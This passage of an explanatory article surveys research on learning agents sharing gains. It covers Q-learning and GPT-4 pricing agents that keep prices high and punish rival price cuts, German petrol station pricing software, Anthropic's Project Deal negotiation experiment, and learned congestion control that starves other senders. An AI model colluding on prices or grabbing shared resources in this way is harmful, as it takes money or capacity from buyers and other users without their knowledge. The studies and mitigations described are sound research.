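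The researchers then forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. In a typical case, both sellers had been charging 1.78. Whatever the size of the cut, the other seller lowered its price by about 13% in the next period, to around 1.54. The first seller also charged a low price in that period, and both then gradually raised their prices again. In most cases, this punishment ended after five to seven periods. Cutting the price reduced the first seller's discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

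After a small price cut, both sellers briefly charged less than the reduced price, which fits punishment but not a simple drift back to the usual price. The sellers never punished each other forever, because agents that explore have to recover from accidental price cuts, as they do from accidental defections in the prisoner's dilemma.

### What the buyers lose

The two learners begin with the same costs and settings, so neither has an advantage on average. Within a single session, however, they often divide earnings only roughly evenly because they settle on slightly different prices. They charged the same constant price in 28% of sessions and different constant prices in another 37%, while in the rest their prices moved in cycles. Under the simulation's demand formula, a seller charging 1.74 earns 24% more than a rival charging 1.82.

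The table compares outcomes for customers at the competitive price and at a typical learned price, calculated with the same formula per 100 potential customers. The buyers' gain is what the products are worth to them minus what they pay.

| | Both charge 1.47 | Both charge 1.78 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of each seller | 22 | 32 |
| Buyers' gain | 72 | 44 |
| Total for sellers and buyers | 116 | 109 |
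| Units sold | 94 | 83 |
| Gini index of the sellers' profits | 0 | 0 |

The sellers together gain 20 and the buyers lose about 28. Nobody receives the difference, which is lost because some customers stop buying. Yet each seller earns the same profit as the others at both prices, and the sum, the product and the lowest of their profits are all higher at 1.78.

When Calvano and colleagues gave one of two self-interested learning sellers lower costs, both still kept prices high at buyers' expense, but the high-cost seller gained more in proportion to what it would have earned under competition. With costs of 1 and 0.5, the ratio of its profit to its competitive profit was about 1.27 times the same ratio for its rival. Maximizing total profit would have required the high-cost seller to give up sales to its rival, and because the sellers couldn't pay each other, it would have received nothing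 in return.

### How readily Q-learners collude

With moderate settings, the sellers needed an average of 850,000 periods of learning to settle, which is about eight years if they change prices every five minutes. But prices start to rise much earlier, and companies could also train their software in simulations before using it.

Training in advance is less useful when a seller later faces a competitor it did not train with. Calvano and colleagues paired learners that had already settled with new partners. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered to a somewhat lower level than before in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Like agents from separate training runs in bargaining games, the sellers had learned conventions that worked mainly with their own partners. Adding sellers also reduced the gain, to 64% with three and 56% with four.

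The main challenge to these findings is that they may not apply outside simulations. *Artificial Collusion*, which analyzes the same type of algorithm, concludes that Q-learners can learn to collude only on timescales that don't matter to a company. The learners also have to start at the same moment, with the same algorithm, learning settings and menu of prices. That much coordination between competitors suggests an explicit cartel agreement, in which case independent learning would not be the cause of the high prices. Companies would also have little reason to keep using this algorithm, since the first alternative rule in the analysis outperforms it.

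Companies might still arrive at cooperative software without an agreement. Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, notes that ordinary Q-learners that start out undercutting each other can get stuck, because escaping requires them to try high prices at the same time. He lets each company bias its own learner and assumes that the company finds the most profitable bias, for instance by testing different versions. In Calvano and colleagues' market, companies that chose selfishly could settle on biases that kept prices mostly above the competitive level. A learner that always cooperated wouldn't last, because an ordinary Q-learner would exploit it. Compte doesn't model how companies would find the best bias, so his result doesn't answer the objection about time.

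### Language models that set prices

Language models can set prices without a long training period in the market. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) used almost the same market but had GPT-4 set both sellers' prices. In each of 300 periods, each model was given its costs, recent prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous period. It then wrote new notes and chose a price. The researchers told each model to maximise long-run profit, but not how customers respond to prices or that its competitor was also a language model.

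These models are independent learners only in a loose sense. Each adapts to its own results through the history and notes in its prompt, but its weights don't change.

Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. The first prompt ended with a warning not to undermine profitability. The second encouraged risky or aggressive prices and mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices over the last 50 periods were above the competitive level with both prompts, but they were much higher with the first, and total profits were close to those of a monopoly. When asked, models given the first prompt also answered that undercutting increases sales, so missing information didn't cause the difference.

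The models' notes help explain the high prices. Some included a wish to avoid a price war, more often with the first prompt. To test whether such statements affected prices, the researchers returned to an earlier point in a run, replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had the model set prices again. It chose substantially higher prices than it originally had. The models also tended to lower their prices after a competitor did, and this effect faded over several periods, much like the Q-learners' punishments.

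Fish and colleagues report that their main results hold with GPT-5.2 and when the sellers use different algorithms, but the size of the effect varies between models. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the first prompt, prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs and the monopoly price in about 5%. With the second prompt, prices exceeded the competitive level in only 29% of runs, and the average price was below that level.

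The two sellers' prices in Garra's runs usually stayed close together, whether high or low, so here too the division between sellers did not indicate how customers fared.

Language models can also cooperate by dividing up a market, as the sellers in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) did when they chose how much of several goods to supply rather than what to charge. This reduces competition for each part of the market, again at the customers' expense.

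Garra tested several ways to protect buyers. A warning in the prompt lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Expected damages worked better, bringing prices under the first prompt close to that level. Damages reduce a seller's payoff by an amount that depends on how far its price exceeds the competitive level, so part of the customers' loss counts in the seller's own reward. Adding a third seller had the strongest effect, pushing prices below the competitive benchmark for the three-seller market under both prompts.

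### German petrol stations

Companies rarely disclose how their pricing software works, so evidence from real markets is scarce. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Public data tracked each station's prices but not whether it had adopted the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden shifts in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes or faster responses to competitors.

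Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, explain in a summary with the same title that a station counted as an adopter if at least two of four such signs appeared within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test. Adopters might have differed from other stations in ways that also affected their profits, so to isolate the software's effect, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it to predict whether each station would.

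Adopting the software raised stations' margins, the difference between price and cost, by roughly 15%. Margins rose only at stations with local competitors, which suggests that the software weakened competition rather than just helping stations predict demand. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. In an earlier working paper, Assad reported smaller increases of 9% for stations with competitors and 28% in two-station markets where both adopted, so the pattern is more certain than the exact figures.

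In markets where all stations had adopted algorithmic pricing, a station became more likely to immediately cut its price when a competitor did, but not more likely to follow a price increase. This resembles the punishment that Calvano and colleagues saw in simulations, but simple price matching would look similar.

The German study is the strongest evidence of harm in a working market, though it can't show that independent learning caused the harm. The researchers didn't know what algorithms the stations used or whether competing stations bought software from the same company. Software from a shared supplier might have combined the stations' data and coordinated their prices, in which case the stations would not have been learning independently. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence that the petrol brands or software companies behaved anticompetitively. The study measures how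 much margins rose, but not how evenly rival stations shared the gains.

Competition law gives customers limited protection if pricing software learns to cooperate by itself. According to Clark and Ershov, a company that adopts pricing software on its own doesn't break the law in most countries, because the law mainly targets explicit communication between competitors.

### When one side has a stronger agent

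Agents can also differ in how well they negotiate. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude asked each participant what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each had a $100 budget. The agents then negotiated on the company's messaging platform for a week without consulting the people they represented.

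Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel with the same participants. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an equal chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Participants exchanged goods based on only one of the all-Opus markets, in which agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The comparison between strong and weak agents therefore uses people's real belongings and preferences, but nobody carried out the trades.

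For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference was about an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. If the effects add up, an item would sell for about $5 more when Opus sold it to Haiku than when Haiku sold it to Opus. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. People whose agent was Opus also completed about two more deals on average.

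Participants hardly noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. Their fairness ratings for individual deals, from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), averaged 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

An average near 4 doesn't necessarily mean that people considered each deal fair, because ratings of 2 and 6 also average to 4. Even careful participants would have had trouble spotting the disadvantage, since a few dollars is normal variation in the price of a used item and they didn't know which model had negotiated each deal. Anthropic could detect the disadvantage only by comparing many deals for the same items.

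Participants' negotiating instructions seemed to matter less. Telling agents to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices set by sellers who gave that instruction.

The experiment and the sums involved were small, and all the participants were volunteers from one company who knew they were dealing with colleagues. Anthropic assigned the models at random but not the trades, so Opus may have done better partly by finding better opportunities. The models also didn't learn from their deals, so Project Deal shows how unequal ability can affect the division of gains, but not whether learning would widen or narrow the gap.

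### Learning to share an internet connection

When several senders share an internet link, each sets its own sending rate. If their combined rate exceeds the link's capacity, packets queue, which causes delays, and the link eventually drops some of them.

Classical congestion control shares capacity fairly through a simple rule. Each sender raises its rate in fixed steps until packets go missing, then cuts it by a fixed proportion. If two senders with rates of 60 and 20 both halve them, the rates become 30 and 10, and the gap shrinks from 40 to 20. When both then add the same amount, the gap stays the same. Repeating this brings the two rates together, even though neither sender knows the other's rate.

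Newer systems learn how fast to send. Aurora, a deep reinforcement learning system, learned in a simulation with no competing senders to maximise

10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss.

In *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control*, Liao, Tian and colleagues (2024) ran several Aurora senders on an emulated link, and one sender left the others with no share of the capacity.

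Aurora is only partial evidence about independent learning, because it had finished learning before it met any competitors. Vivace, another system, is a better example because it keeps adjusting to its own results while it sends. A sender with rate x tries to maximise

x^0.9 − 900x × (growth in delay) − 11.25x × (loss rate).

This reward encourages even sharing, although it includes no comparison with other senders. Because of the exponent 0.9, a small increase in rate adds less reward if the sender is already fast. Any delay or loss that the increase causes is multiplied by the sender's whole rate, so the penalty is larger for a fast sender. Aurora's formula has neither feature. According to Liao and colleagues, Vivace guarantees a fair equilibrium when all senders use the same method.

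Reaching that equilibrium can take too long to be useful. When Liao and colleagues started three Vivace senders 40 seconds apart on a link with a round-trip time of 120 milliseconds, the senders barely reached equal shares before they finished. Making Vivace learn in larger steps solved this problem, but with a round-trip time of 12 milliseconds, the faster version hardly settled.

Aurora's behaviour also depends on how it was trained. In *Fair-Aurora*, a student project, Mbrice and Liu (2026) trained their own version and had two copies share a simulated link. They measured fairness with Jain's index, which is the square of the senders' total throughput divided by the product of the number of senders and the sum of their squared throughputs. It equals 1 when all shares are equal and 0.5 when one of two senders gets everything. The two copies averaged 0.90, much fairer than in Liao and colleagues'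 test but still far from an even split, since two senders also score 0.90 when one gets twice as much as the other. Mbrice and Liu suggest that their version backed off more readily because it had trained on links that randomly lost up to 5% of packets.

### Putting fairness into the training

Mbrice and Liu tried to make Aurora fairer by penalising a sender whenever its throughput exceeded its estimated equal share of the link. The table shows the results when the modified sender shared a link with an ordinary Aurora sender. The last two columns give each sender's throughput in megabits per second.

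| Strength of penalty | Jain's index | Modified sender | Ordinary sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 3.1 | 0.4 |

None of these pairs shared as evenly as two ordinary Aurora senders, and the strongest penalty produced the greediest sender. Mbrice and Liu attribute this to the modified sender starting with the link to itself, when taking all of the capacity incurred no penalty. It may have learned to speed up early and then keep its share. They trained each version only once, so the differences could be partly due to chance.

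Liao and colleagues instead trained senders together in a simulated network. Their system, Astraea, gives all senders a shared reward based on throughput, delay, loss, fairness and stability. Training uses information from every sender, but afterwards each sender relies only on its own measurements. When all senders used Astraea, the average Jain's index was 0.991. With two senders, that index would mean one gets about 1.2 times as much as the other. Astraea also reached a stable division up to 8.4 times as fast as existing methods, with similar or better overall performance.

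These results come from emulated links and tests on the real internet, so they are closer to deployment than most experiments with explicit fairness objectives. However, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Achieving Fairness Generalizability for Learning-based Congestion Control with Jury* that current systems, including Astraea, fail to share links both fairly and efficiently across a wide range of networks.

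Fairness among copies of one system also doesn't guarantee fairness to other systems. Liao and colleagues report that Astraea is about as fair to senders using classical methods as earlier learned systems are, so its large improvement in fairness was mainly among its own senders. In Mbrice and Liu's simulation, an ordinary Aurora sender got 9.5 times the throughput of a sender using CUBIC, a classical method. With the penalty for exceeding an equal share, the ratio rose to 13. Making Aurora more sensitive to packet loss reduced the ratio to 5.2.

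The ratio of 9.5 overstates the harm to the CUBIC sender, which lost an average of 24% of the throughput it would have had on its own. Much of Aurora's advantage came from using capacity that CUBIC would have left idle. With the version of Aurora that was more sensitive to packet loss, CUBIC's average throughput loss fell to 12%, though the shares were still very unequal.
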